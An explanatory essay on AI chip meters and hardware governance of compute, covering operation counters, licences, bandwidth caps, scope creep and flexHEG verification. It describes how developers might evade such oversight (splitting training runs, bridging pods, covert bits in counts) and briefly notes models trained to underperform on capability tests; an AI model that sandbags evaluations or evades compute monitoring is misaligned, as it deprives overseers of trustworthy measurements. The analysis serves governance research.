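# Limits on what AI chip meters can observe, and whether they keep the rules from widening

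## What chip meters measure and how their scope can grow

An AI chip meter counts how much work a processor does, in a way that an outside party, usually a regulator, can rely on. It is built into the processor's circuits or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). Some proposals for governing AI limit these meters to aggregates (totals or averages over many operations), such as operations per day or energy used, which leave no record of what the chip computed. A meter limited in this way has no access to an AI model, the data behind it, or the name of the customer who rented the chip.

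One reason for the restriction is political. A government might install a device to count operations and later want it to enforce a *content rule*, which governs what people compute (for example, which kinds of model a company may train, or on what data). Or it might want to enforce a *customer rule*, which governs who may use the computing power. Whether a government can use a meter that reads neither content nor customers to enforce such rules depends partly on the meter and partly on the things around it.

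### Chips, clusters and counts

An *accelerator*, or AI chip, is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100. *Training* produces an AI model by running a large body of data through accelerators and repeatedly adjusting the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. *Inference* is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training a leading model takes far more arithmetic than one chip could do in a useful time, so developers join many accelerators into a *cluster*. The *interconnect* is the set of links that let the chips exchange data fast enough to work on one model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale at which leading developers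 train.

Regulators use two units. A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and is the usual unit for the computation that goes into training. *Total processing performance* (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. It is the chip's rate of operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 8,000. An official can work out TPP from the specification sheet because it measures what a chip could do, but someone has to count a FLOP total because it measures work already done.

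Accelerators already do much of the counting. They produce *telemetry*, readings of their own power draw, utilization, temperature and the like, which data-centre operators use to find faults and tune performance. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, the H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and link traffic. The table below gives the quantities that O'Gara and colleagues list as candidates for a governance meter, and the activity each one indicates.

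| Quantity | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Volume of memory transfers | Movement of weights, intermediate results and batches of data |
| Volume of interconnect traffic | Training or inference across several chips |
| Volume of traffic on the PCIe link to the host computer | Saving copies of a model, distributed training, loading data |
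| Energy | How heavily the hardware is in use |
| Clock cycles | How heavily the hardware is in use |

Every row is a total, and none contains model weights or anyone's data. But as the right-hand column shows, a total can carry some information about the kind of work behind it. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish *compute accounting*, which only adds up activity, from *workload classification*, which infers from patterns in the readings whether a cluster is training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. Both can use the same counters. *Detailed verification* goes further and checks properties of the model or dataset.

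Existing counters would work poorly for regulation because the chip's user can reset them. A governance meter has to resist tampering by the user, and one component for this is a counter that can only go up and that keeps its value when the power goes off. Memory that survives a power cut writes slowly and wears out, so a chip cannot save a count of trillions of operations at every step. The compromise in the workshop report is to save the value at intervals, perhaps hourly, and to fit a capacitor that holds enough charge to save it once more if the power fails.

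The regulator must also know that a reading came from a real chip. It can check this through *attestation*, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or configuration. The chip generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one inside and releases the public one in advance. It then signs its readings with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The signature identifies the particular chip, although the count does not identify the customer.

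### Why governments want the counts

Computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a great deal of electricity, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and operations can be counted. The EU AI Act therefore presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above 10²⁶ operations until it was revoked in January 2025. Ansari points out that both schemes relied on figures the developers supplied, with no independent technical check. A trustworthy meter would provide that check, and rival states that had agreed to limit training might want the same assurance about each other.

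Export control provides a different motive. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to certain countries, but a seller may not know where a chip goes after it is sold. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed mechanisms on the chip itself to help enforce these restrictions. One attraction was that officials could then target particular uses and users instead of restricting exports so broadly. Rules about customers were therefore among the original reasons for wanting governable chips, and adopting them would not be a departure from the purpose of hardware built for export control. The worry about later rules is strongest when a government introduces a meter for something narrower, such as checking a training threshold.

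### Sensor, identity records and lever

A control system for chips has up to three parts, and proposals often fail to distinguish them. The *sensor* takes readings. The *identity records* show who owns or rents each chip. The *lever* is whatever someone can withhold or slow down when a rule requires it. A household electricity supply has the same parts: the meter records kilowatt-hours, the company's accounts list the tenant, and a switch can cut the power.

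Identity records are mostly kept off the chip. CNAS said that on-chip mechanisms would need to be supported by some way to track who owns data-centre accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues propose putting each chip's public key in a registry, so that a verifier could compare a signed reading with an ownership record. The owner may not be the user, since cloud companies own many accelerators and rent them out. The renter's name is in the cloud company's billing system, or in "know your customer" files that record the customer's identity, ultimate owners and stated purpose, which a law may require the company to keep. Ansari treats the chip registry, the customer check and the on-chip meter as separate mechanisms at different stages of readiness. The registry and the customer check need engineering and coordination, while a meter secure enough for governance still needs basic development.

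A recurring proposal in the hardware literature is the *operating licence*, a signed, expiring permission that a chip must hold to run at full speed. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposed a version that could be added to existing chips through a firmware update and would disable any chip without an up-to-date licence from a regulator. In the fuller description by O'Gara and colleagues, a licence states how much work it covers, and it can also carry the device's number and a serial number that prevents reuse. The chip checks the regulator's signature and starts work, and the meter counts down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows; in one scheme that Ansari describes, it falls to 1% of its normal performance. The idea has a commercial precedent in the licences Intel already sells to unlock functions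 on some of its processors.

Rules can also be enforced without licences. A chip might block data exchange with more than a set number of other chips, a cloud company can suspend an account, and a government can deny an export permit. Some meters would only report and could not control the chip, so the rules would be enforced with ordinary fines.

*Limited observation* means designing a mechanism so that it has no access to weights, data or customer identity. It is a technical form of data minimization, the principle of collecting no more than a task needs. It restricts only the sensor. The licence just described contains an amount of work and perhaps some numbers, but not the regulator's reason for granting or refusing it. An official who wants to cut off a particular company can look up its device numbers in the register and decline to renew, without any reading from the chips. CNAS gave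 two examples of when an operating licence would be useful, and a count of operations could establish neither: the owner turns out to have acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, or the user refuses to take part in a verification process that the law requires.

Any system with good identity records and a means of enforcement can therefore apply customer rules, even if its sensor measures very little. Content rules are harder to apply because someone has to determine the content, either by inferring it from the sensor's readings or by using a source outside the chip.

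### Four ways for a system to grow

*Scope expansion* is the use of a mechanism for purposes, people or rules beyond those it was introduced for. It is commonly called function creep. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), Bert-Jaap Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase, although nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity", where the "proper activity" is roughly what the system is supposed to be for. The change is transformative because the system becomes a different kind of thing, and imperceptible because it looks like a little more of the same. For Koops, this imperceptibility separates creep from innovation, because part of the concern is that people have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change needs discussion.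 Scope expansion is a broader term than function creep because it also includes changes that a legislature debates openly and passes knowingly.

Function creep can happen without anyone altering the original device. *Function creep and privacy*, a Dutch study from the research centre WODC, uses the term for both adding functions to an existing system and linking its data to another system with a different function. Joining a chip meter's reports to a customer database would be linking.

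Swedish surveillance law shows how each expansion of a power can look small when it is compared with the previous one instead of the starting point. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Markus Naarttijärvi, Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes an act of the early 1970s that allowed preventive phone-tapping of foreigners whom Sweden regarded as members of terrorist organizations but could not deport. It usually affected no more than three people a year. Official committees in the late 1980s considered wider powers and rejected them as incompatible with legal certainty. In 2007 a new act gave the security service a general mandate for preventive surveillance against terrorism and certain other security crimes, and the government cited the old act as proof that this was not unprecedented.

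A hypothetical chip law can illustrate four ways a meter's scope can grow. Suppose the law requires every accelerator in a cluster of more than 10,000 to report one number a day, the count of operations it has performed. A regulator uses these counts to find undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The regulator might suspect that some firms disguise training as inference, and order a firmware update that makes the meter record second-by-second interconnect traffic as well as the daily total.

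Without any change to the meter, the tax authority could also obtain the daily totals and compare them with the revenue that cloud companies declare. This would be a *new purpose for the same data*. An article from the AI Now Institute describes a more familiar case, in which a system that controls workers' access to company grounds ends up tracking their attendance.

An amendment might lower the threshold from 10,000 chips to 100, which would bring in university machine rooms and small companies, and a treaty might then extend the requirement to other countries. The system would cover *more people or places* but measure the same things about each.

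Finally, a *stronger penalty* might replace the fine for a missed report, holding the chip at 1% of its speed until the regulator issues a licence. A system that began as little more than a sensor would then also control how fast the chip runs.

Limiting what a meter can observe directly restricts only the first kind of growth, more data, and only while nobody can change what the meter reads. It also restricts new purposes somewhat, since a single daily total has fewer uses than a detailed log. It doesn't limit how many people the rule covers or how severe the penalty is. Nor does it protect the legal safeguards around the data, which can weaken while the official purpose stays the same. In the chip example, a thirty-day limit on keeping the reports could become ten years.

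Some advocates of hardware mechanisms see room for growth as an advantage. O'Gara and colleagues argue that flexible mechanisms are more valuable because chips take years to design and nobody can foresee every policy need. They also warn of government overreach and call for clear definitions of who may read what. CNAS suggested that new export rules might arrive as a software update, and that security features, once mandatory, could stay unused until a threat appeared. This flexibility would let a good government respond quickly to a new danger, but it worries people who expect a worse government to inherit the hardware.

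### Reading little, or revealing little

An alternative to limited observation is *limited disclosure*, which lets a mechanism examine a workload but release only agreed answers about it, such as "under the threshold". Suppose a developer has to show that it left a certain dataset out of a training run. A meter that counts operations cannot verify this because it has no access to the data. Under limited disclosure, a sealed area of the chip called a trusted execution environment could check the training data and give the regulator a signed "yes" or "no", while the data stayed with the developer.

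A meter with limited observation can't reveal data it has no access to, but if only disclosure is limited, protection depends on controlling what leaves the device and who may change the questions the meter answers. It is unsettled how much access a checking processor would need. O'Gara and colleagues think performance counters might be enough for tasks such as workload classification, but that the processor might instead have to inspect the accelerator's working memory. They add that wider access increases the risk of leaks and gives attackers more targets.

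Supporters of aggregate-only meters argue that a device with no access to content cannot be used to police content, whoever controls it later. Supporters of limited disclosure, including the designers of flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would put a rule-checking processor beside the accelerator), argue that many worthwhile rules depend on facts about the workload and that a well-built device can check those facts without exposing them. Advocates of legal limits argue that circuits cannot restrain whoever controls the firmware, registers and licences, so any technical restriction needs legal backing. The most sceptical critics doubt that even a law would hold once the technology exists, and would prefer that nobody build it.

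## The case for recording only operations, bandwidth or cluster size

Current proposals for chip meters rely mainly on three aggregate quantities: the number of operations a chip performs, the bandwidth between chips, and the number of chips that work together. With all three, a regulator could judge, without seeing the model or the data, whether a company had the means to carry out a very large training run.

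### Counting operations on each chip

The simplest design puts a protected counter on every accelerator. At agreed intervals, a small security module on the chip reads the count, signs it and sends it to a verifier, who might be a national regulator, an outside auditor or a treaty inspector. The verifier checks the signature, subtracts the previous reading to find the work done since then, and adds up the results for all the chips a company has declared. The largest training runs take months, so a daily report would be frequent enough.

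The meter could count clock cycles instead of counting operations directly. O'Gara and colleagues report that James Petrie, a researcher on hardware governance, favours clock cycles because they are fairly easy to track and less open to tampering. A chip can perform only a limited number of operations per cycle, so the cycle count sets an upper limit on the work done, although the clock also runs while the chip waits for data. Metering several quantities would let the regulator check each against the others.

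The reporting threshold in the former US executive order, 10²⁶ operations, gives an idea of the sums involved. Suppose a company trains a model on 32,000 accelerators for 90 days, and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is about 40% of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

32,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

Each chip's share is about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. The daily figure is nearly twice what a 64-bit counter can hold, so a counter of single operations would overflow after about 13 hours. Counting in millions of operations avoids this and is easily precise enough for a threshold of this size.

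Ansari puts on-chip counting in the category "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough chips in use would have that hardware.

How engineers build the counter also affects how much it can observe. Petrie's design spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each counting down an allowance. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. In the flexHEG design, a separate guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure counts by monitoring every instruction and data transfer that enters or leaves the accelerator. It could send out the same daily number as Petrie's blocks, but it would have access to far more information. The cheapest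 option is to adapt the performance counters that accelerators already contain. These observe little, but Ansari judges them the weakest against a hostile user because firmware can reach them. He suggests adapted counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and the enclosed processor for international verification, which would put the device with the widest access where the parties trust each other least.

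### One large run or many small ones

A total does not show how a company divided up the work. Suppose the 32,000 chips belong to a cloud company, and 100 customers each rent 320 of them for the same 90 days to train their own models. Each customer uses about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold. But every chip records the same number as in the single large run, so the readings add up to 10²⁶.

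A low total is more informative than a high one. If all of a company's chips together have performed fewer than 10²⁶ operations since it began training, no model it trained on them can have crossed the threshold. A regulator could clear most universities and small firms using the counts alone, which would be ambiguous only for companies with a great deal of hardware.

Clearing a company in this way works only if it has declared all the chips it used. A developer could spread one run over several cloud companies so that each sees only a small part, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In theory, BLOOM's developer could have presented the training as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

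Recording the links between chips helps with both problems. In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips processes a different batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then average their results before the next step, and steps may be only seconds apart. A hundred groups of 320 chips therefore cannot train one model together by the usual methods if the groups cannot exchange data quickly. A record of the links would also help a verifier notice chips that a company had left out of its report, which is one reason O'Gara and colleagues give for checking a cluster's configuration.

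The former US order combined computing power and networking in a similar way. According to Ansari, cloud companies had to report clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. That rule was based on a cluster's capacity, unlike the 10²⁶ threshold, which was based on the total operations performed. The cluster in the example sustains 1.28 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about an eighth of the capacity figure, but would still reach 10²⁶ operations in three months.

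In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" that would stop training runs above an agreed size, partly through chips that halt when they reach a fixed number of operations. They want the number of operations to be the main trigger because it is objective and lets a regulator act before a model is finished. Interconnect bandwidth and memory traffic affect what a cluster can actually do, but Al Ramiah and colleagues consider them too complex and variable to provide a clear threshold, so they would keep them for follow-up checks.

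### Capping bandwidth outside a fixed group

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a way to limit training runs that does not need a count. Their *fixed set* is a group of chips, or pod, that can exchange data at full speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside.

O'Gara and colleagues describe how a limit on cluster size might work. The manufacturer would assemble the chips into a pod and authorize each one to connect only to the others. A hardware root of trust, a component whose instructions the owner cannot change, would protect those connections. The chips would check for altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and shut down if they found either.

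The size of the pod then limits the speed of any single run. At the rate in the earlier example, a pod of 320 chips would need about 25 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The system has to identify neighbouring chips and restrict traffic leaving the pod, but it can do both locally and continuously, without reporting to anyone. A regulator would probably still want some proof that the pod was intact, and O'Gara and colleagues list proving this remotely as an unsolved problem.

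How low the bandwidth limit must be is also unsettled. Ansari mentions a proposal to allow less than one gigabyte per second outside the pod, which grew out of a consultation by the US export-control agency. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights occupies 2,000 gigabytes, so sending a full set of changes through a single link at that speed would take 33 minutes, which is far too slow for ordinary training. But if the limit applied to each chip separately, a pod of 320 chips could split the transfer across its links and finish in about six seconds, so an effective cap would have to cover the pod's combined traffic.

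Even a cap on the whole pod may become less effective as training methods change. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained on groups of chips in different places, combined results only once every 38 minutes, longer than the 33 minutes in the calculation above. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models. He found no published analysis of what limit would prevent the largest runs and still allow legitimate scientific computing.

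The owner might also get around the restriction by routing data through the host computer instead of the direct links between chips, though this would be slower. Another way is to tamper with a few chips and use them as a bridge between pods, passing along only the averaged results. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this could be much cheaper than defeating a mechanism on every chip. The restriction would also make routine repairs difficult for honest users, because chips in large clusters often fail and a replacement is not part of the original set.

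The same workshop report also describes an *adjustable cap*. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of the chips it connects to, and a regulator can raise or lower how many others it may communicate with. This would make repairs and policy changes easier. However, the report suggests setting the cap according to what the chip's owner has permission to do, so the regulator would need to know who the owner was, even though the chip would not need that information.

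Ansari rates bandwidth limits built into the chips as "speculative", his lowest category. He rates limits on cluster size that use external equipment as "near-term", which means they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

### Recording how many chips are linked

A regulator could also record the cluster's size without restricting it. In the earlier example, the record would show whether the chips formed one group of 32,000 or 100 groups of 320, which would resolve the ambiguity in the operation count.

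Cluster management software already contains this information, and a cooperative company could export it. But O'Gara and colleagues doubt that such software would be secure against a company that wanted to cheat. Hardware measurements are harder to fake but cover less of the cluster. A server's processor can detect only the connections within its own machine, and a network switch can detect only the devices plugged into it.

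A verifier would therefore have to assemble the total from many partial records, which requires identifying the chips as well as counting them. If two switches each report 64 chips, the cluster might contain 128 chips, or fewer if the switches are counting some of the same ones. Device numbers would reveal any overlap, but they would also create a record of which chips were connected. That record is more detailed than a total such as "32,000", and anyone with an ownership register could match it to companies.

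One way to measure cluster size is to encrypt all the traffic that leaves an accelerator and control which other chips receive the keys. The number of keys issued would then show how many chips could work together. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the host computer, but O'Gara and colleagues expect chips would need similar circuits for the faster links between accelerators. Developers might want that encryption anyway, because it would make a model's weights harder to steal from the network.

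The measuring equipment can also sit outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes observing the uplink, the connection between a data centre and the outside world, and describes several earlier ideas for off-chip monitoring. One, published in 2024 by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, uses external network equipment to enforce bandwidth limits that would separate one kind of workload from another. Another uses network taps, which copy the traffic itself, so a device outside the chip doesn't necessarily observe less than one on it, though it may be easier to install.

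Ansari does not separately rate records of cluster size. The closest entries in his survey are cloud companies' billing and configuration records, which he considers deployable now, and external limits on cluster size.

| | Operation counter | Fixed set | Cluster-size record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Operations or clock cycles | Identities of neighbouring chips and traffic leaving the pod | Number of linked chips, usually worked out from their identities |
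| Where | On each accelerator | On accelerators or in external network equipment | On accelerators, in switches or in management software |
| How often | At an agreed interval, such as daily | Continuously, within the pod | At an agreed interval or when the cluster changes |
| Who receives the reading | Regulator, auditor or treaty inspector | Possibly nobody, apart from proof that the pod is intact | Regulator, auditor or treaty inspector |
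| Maturity, according to Ansari | Requires R&D | Speculative on the chip, near-term in external equipment | Not rated separately; cloud records are deployable now |

### How much a daily count can carry

Developers worry that any channel from their chips to a regulator could leak the model. For a daily count, arithmetic can largely settle that worry. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If each of 32,000 chips sends one 64-bit number a day, the whole cluster sends about two million bits a day:

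1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ (32,000 × 64) ≈ 7.8 million days, or about 21,000 years

This is a limit on how much data the channel can carry, so it holds even if someone has secretly altered the meter to send pieces of the model disguised as counts. Signing each report would add several hundred bits and cut the time to a few thousand years. An accurate count reveals far less, since the regulator could guess most of its digits in advance.

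The result depends heavily on how often the chips report. If they sent the same 64-bit number every second instead of every day, the channel could carry all the weights during the example's 90-day training run. An official could describe this change as an improvement in accuracy that adds no new kind of reading, even though it would remove the protection of having a channel too small to carry the weights.

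A low limit on data also does not protect small facts. One bit can reveal whether a company trained a model on a particular database, or whether a workload was training at all. Thirty-three bits can distinguish more than eight billion people, so a single 64-bit report could identify any customer on Earth. A corrupted meter with access to the training data could hide its answer in the last digit of an ordinary count, using even for yes and odd for no. The regulator's other staff would be unlikely to notice, because the last digit of a large count looks random.

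An aggregate-only design needs a narrow output, which protects the weights even if the meter can read them. The meter must also have no access to information about the data or the customer, because small facts could leak through even a narrow output. Without that access, the count itself may still hint at the kind of work.

### A missing capability compared with a promise

Protecting secrets is one argument for limiting what the meters can observe. The political argument is that a government can break or repeal a promise not to use a capability, but it cannot use a capability it does not have.

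In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), Harry Surden calls physical and technological barriers *structural constraints* and compares them with laws. A speed limit makes speeding risky, but a driver can still break it and perhaps pay a fine later. If the car's computer caps its speed at 100 miles an hour and the driver cannot get around the cap, the car will not go faster, so no police officer or court is needed to enforce the limit.

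Surden draws on an economic account of why people obey laws. They compare what they would gain from a violation with the penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection and the chance that a court enforces the law. This deterrent is particularly weak against a government that wants to break its own promise about a chip meter. The government may control the agency that would investigate, and it may be able to repeal the promise first, which reduces the penalty to zero. A law against reading training data would then not stop the government, but a meter with no connection to the data still could not read it. Surden's essay is about privacy, and applying it to later officials extends his argument.

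The timescales partly support this extension. The US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations lasted only 15 months, while the estimates for developing secure on-chip mechanisms and getting them into widespread use add up to between five and a half and eight years. Even the lower figure is longer than a US presidential term, so a government that inherited simple counters and wanted to inspect training data might leave office before it could.

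The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because those estimates start from today's chips and a government that already had a secure meter would have solved part of the problem. O'Gara and colleagues also assume that an accelerator lasts around three years, so a large share of the chips in use could be replaced within one term. Still, requiring new hardware would take a public specification, cooperation from manufacturers and a lot of money. A change to the chips themselves would be hard to overlook, unlike function creep in Koops's sense, which goes largely unnoticed.

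Surden also warns that structural constraints can fail suddenly when technology makes an activity easier or cheaper. Anyone could read the personal information in court files, for example, but they had to visit a records office, request boxes of paper and search through thousands of pages. That effort protected most people until courts put searchable documents online, which removed the protection without a vote by any legislature. Sequencing a person's DNA without permission was another example. In 2007, Surden thought cost alone kept it from becoming common, and that cost has since fallen steeply.

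His warning applies mainly to *latent* constraints, which are by-products of current technology. *Explicit* constraints, such as a fence, are ones somebody chose to build. A chip meter would have both kinds. If its designers deliberately gave it no connection to the training data, that constraint is explicit, and better software will not remove it. But if totals reveal little about content only because nobody has yet learned to interpret them well, the constraint is latent. It could disappear without any change to the chip or the law, and old readings would lose their protection along with new ones, so a regulator that had kept ten years of daily counts could apply new methods to all of them.

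Structural constraints also tend to be imprecise, as Surden notes, and block harmless or useful conduct along with the conduct people fear. A meter that cannot be used to enforce a rule against politically unwelcome training data also cannot be used to confirm that a developer left out instructions for building a biological weapon. Someone who wants to check for weapons instructions may reasonably think that protection against political rules is not worth losing that ability, particularly if operation counts become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

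### Who claims privacy, and who claims restraint

Proponents mostly defend these mechanisms on privacy grounds. Ansari summarizes one of the clearest examples, an idea from Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. Cloud companies would add up the chip-hours each customer used and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The 10²⁶-operation run in the earlier example would take about 69 million chip-hours.

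Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal is also meant to protect developers' secrets, but it requires wider access. As Ansari describes it, firmware on the chip would periodically copy the model's weights and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. Inspectors would later check the logs from a sample of chips against the developer's account of the training, using a computer cluster that both sides trusted. The hash discloses very little, but the firmware has to read the weights to produce it, so the device would already have much of the access that a later content rule might need.

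Aarne, Fist and Withers, who wrote the CNAS report, claim that governing chips does not require secret monitoring or "back doors". A user could prove how much computation a training run involved, or which dataset it used, without handing over sensitive data. This claim is about the privacy of data leaving the chip, and they do not present it as a limit on later rules. The US order had a separate reporting requirement for models trained on biological sequence data, and they suggest that such rules could evolve to require formal verification of the dataset, which the proposed hardware could support. This would move the rules from counting operations to checking content, using the same chips.

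O'Gara and colleagues, who discuss government overreach at greater length, say that giving officials unrestricted access would invite abuse. Partly for strategic reasons, they recommend that mechanisms release only narrowly specified data, to as few people as possible and preferably with the owner's knowledge and consent. Armed forces will not want a reporting device that a foreign intelligence service could exploit, and developers who fear that rivals are learning their methods may work faster and take less care. But O'Gara and colleagues also want flexible hardware that can serve future policies, and a meter designed to rule out some of those policies would defeat that aim.

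Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better algorithms to make any fixed number of operations out of date, so they want regulators to be able to revise the threshold quickly. They cite the EU AI Act as a model, since it lets the European Commission update its threshold without full approval from the Parliament. Their plan also includes registers of chips and checks on customers. They chose operations because the measure is clear, not to stop later governments from doing more.

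None of these works argues in full that recording only aggregates would restrain future policy. To make that argument, someone would have to show that officials could not add the missing access through an update, that the readings would stay uninformative as analytical methods improved, and that a government could not get the same facts elsewhere.

The closest proposal comes from O'Gara and colleagues, who suggest that chips should reject any update to their governance mechanisms unless several countries have approved it. They say this might make it harder for a single government to expand surveillance. The restraint would come from divided control over the updates and would last only as long as enough of those governments refused to approve a change.

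## The case for examining workloads inside the device and disclosing only agreed answers

FlexHEG would protect secrets differently. Its guarantee processor reads the workload in detail, so the owner's privacy depends on how little of that information leaves the device. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) present the device as a substitute for an inspector in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a three-part report for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Rival states might accept limits on AI if each could check the other, but it would be extremely hard to find an inspector whom both would trust with their most valuable technology.

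### Why a count of operations is not enough

The flexHEG designers include a limit on the size of training runs, enforced by counting operations, among the first uses they suggest. But regulators mainly want to know what a model can do, and a count is only an indirect guide to that. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report on the design by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), calls training compute "merely a proxy" for a model's capabilities. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calls it an important but imperfect proxy.

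The proxy gets weaker as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ four years later. The 95% range is five to 14 months, so the saving over four years could be anything from elevenfold to nearly 800-fold, but even an elevenfold saving would take the run well below a 10²⁶ threshold. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, which is not the same as how dangerous they are.

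Developers also gain a lot from computation done after the main training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, raised one model's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. By the company's figures, this added about 101,000 chip-hours to the 2.8 million used for the model it started from, an increase of less than 4%. When the finished model answered each question 64 times and the testers took the most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%. A chip meter would count all these operations, but a 4% rise would attract little attention. Answering one question 64 times would also add about as much to the total as answering 64 questions once each.

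Bandwidth limits have a similar weakness. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues trained a small language model on eight separate groups of chips. The groups exchanged 500 times less data than usual, and the model performed as well as one trained in the ordinary way. INTELLECT-1 was trained with a version of the same method at a larger scale, but nobody has shown that it would work for the most advanced models.

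A government with a simple meter could lower its threshold. To keep up with an eight-month halving time for four years, it would have to divide the threshold by 64, which would bring in many smaller developers. Or it could keep the threshold and look for a better sign of danger, such as the training method, the data or the model's test results. Each of these would require access that the meter does not have. The restriction that stops officials from using the meter for content rules may therefore also lead them to ask for a different meter. They would probably ask after some failure of the old one, perhaps a serious accident, when they might give little weight to restraint.

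The flexHEG designers would build in the wider access from the start, but a count of operations could still serve as a trigger. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device might halt training at a certain number of operations until the model has gone through an automated test for dangerous capabilities.

However, wider access does not always produce a better measure. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip searching for flaws in software cannot detect whether the user intends to repair or exploit them. They also consider it a very difficult open problem to prevent developers from training a model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

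### The processor, the enclosure and the interlock

FlexHEG would add a guarantee processor to the accelerator and seal both inside a secure enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 requirements for the system, including access to the accelerator's workload data and the absence of any backdoor for surveillance or control.

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer. Depending on where engineers put it, it could read operation counts, power use, network traffic, the instructions the accelerator receives and the accelerator's memory, which holds the weights and intermediate results. A developer would declare the calculations in a workload, and the processor would repeat a random sample to confirm that the accelerator had done them. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's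 Blackwell chip, enough to double-check the work of one of that chip's 192 main processing units. Its small size also makes it easier to trust, because outsiders could examine a simple open-source processor much more thoroughly than a manufacturer's secret accelerator design.

The enclosure protects this equipment from physical interference. A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows signs of a break-in afterwards, which is enough if inspectors can visit. A *tamper-responsive* one reacts immediately. For example, it might have a mesh of fine conductors in its walls that, when cut, makes the device erase its secret keys. The device could also destroy the accelerator by discharging capacitors into it. Cooling complicates the design because a modern accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for air or liquid might also admit an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne think a state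 could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, although they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

A processor attached to the side of an accelerator might receive false readings, so Petrie and Aarne prefer an *interlock*, a component in the data path itself. In the full design, all data and instructions pass through the interlock on their way into the accelerator, so the guarantee processor can check them without relying on the accelerator's reports. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data. Because the guarantee processor controls the encryption keys, it has a record of which chips can exchange data. Checking each chip alone would miss most of what matters about a large training run, since every chip would appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

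An interlock is more demanding on a busier data path. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between H100s would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, encrypting everything that moves to and from its memory would take 11%, and encrypting the slower connection to the host computer would take only 0.5%. They recommend starting with the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the wider network, because a data centre could replace it without waiting for a new accelerator. But some traffic between chips in the same server never reaches that card. To cover this traffic, the card would have to read the accelerators' memory through other components, and a skilled attacker might be able to fake those readings.

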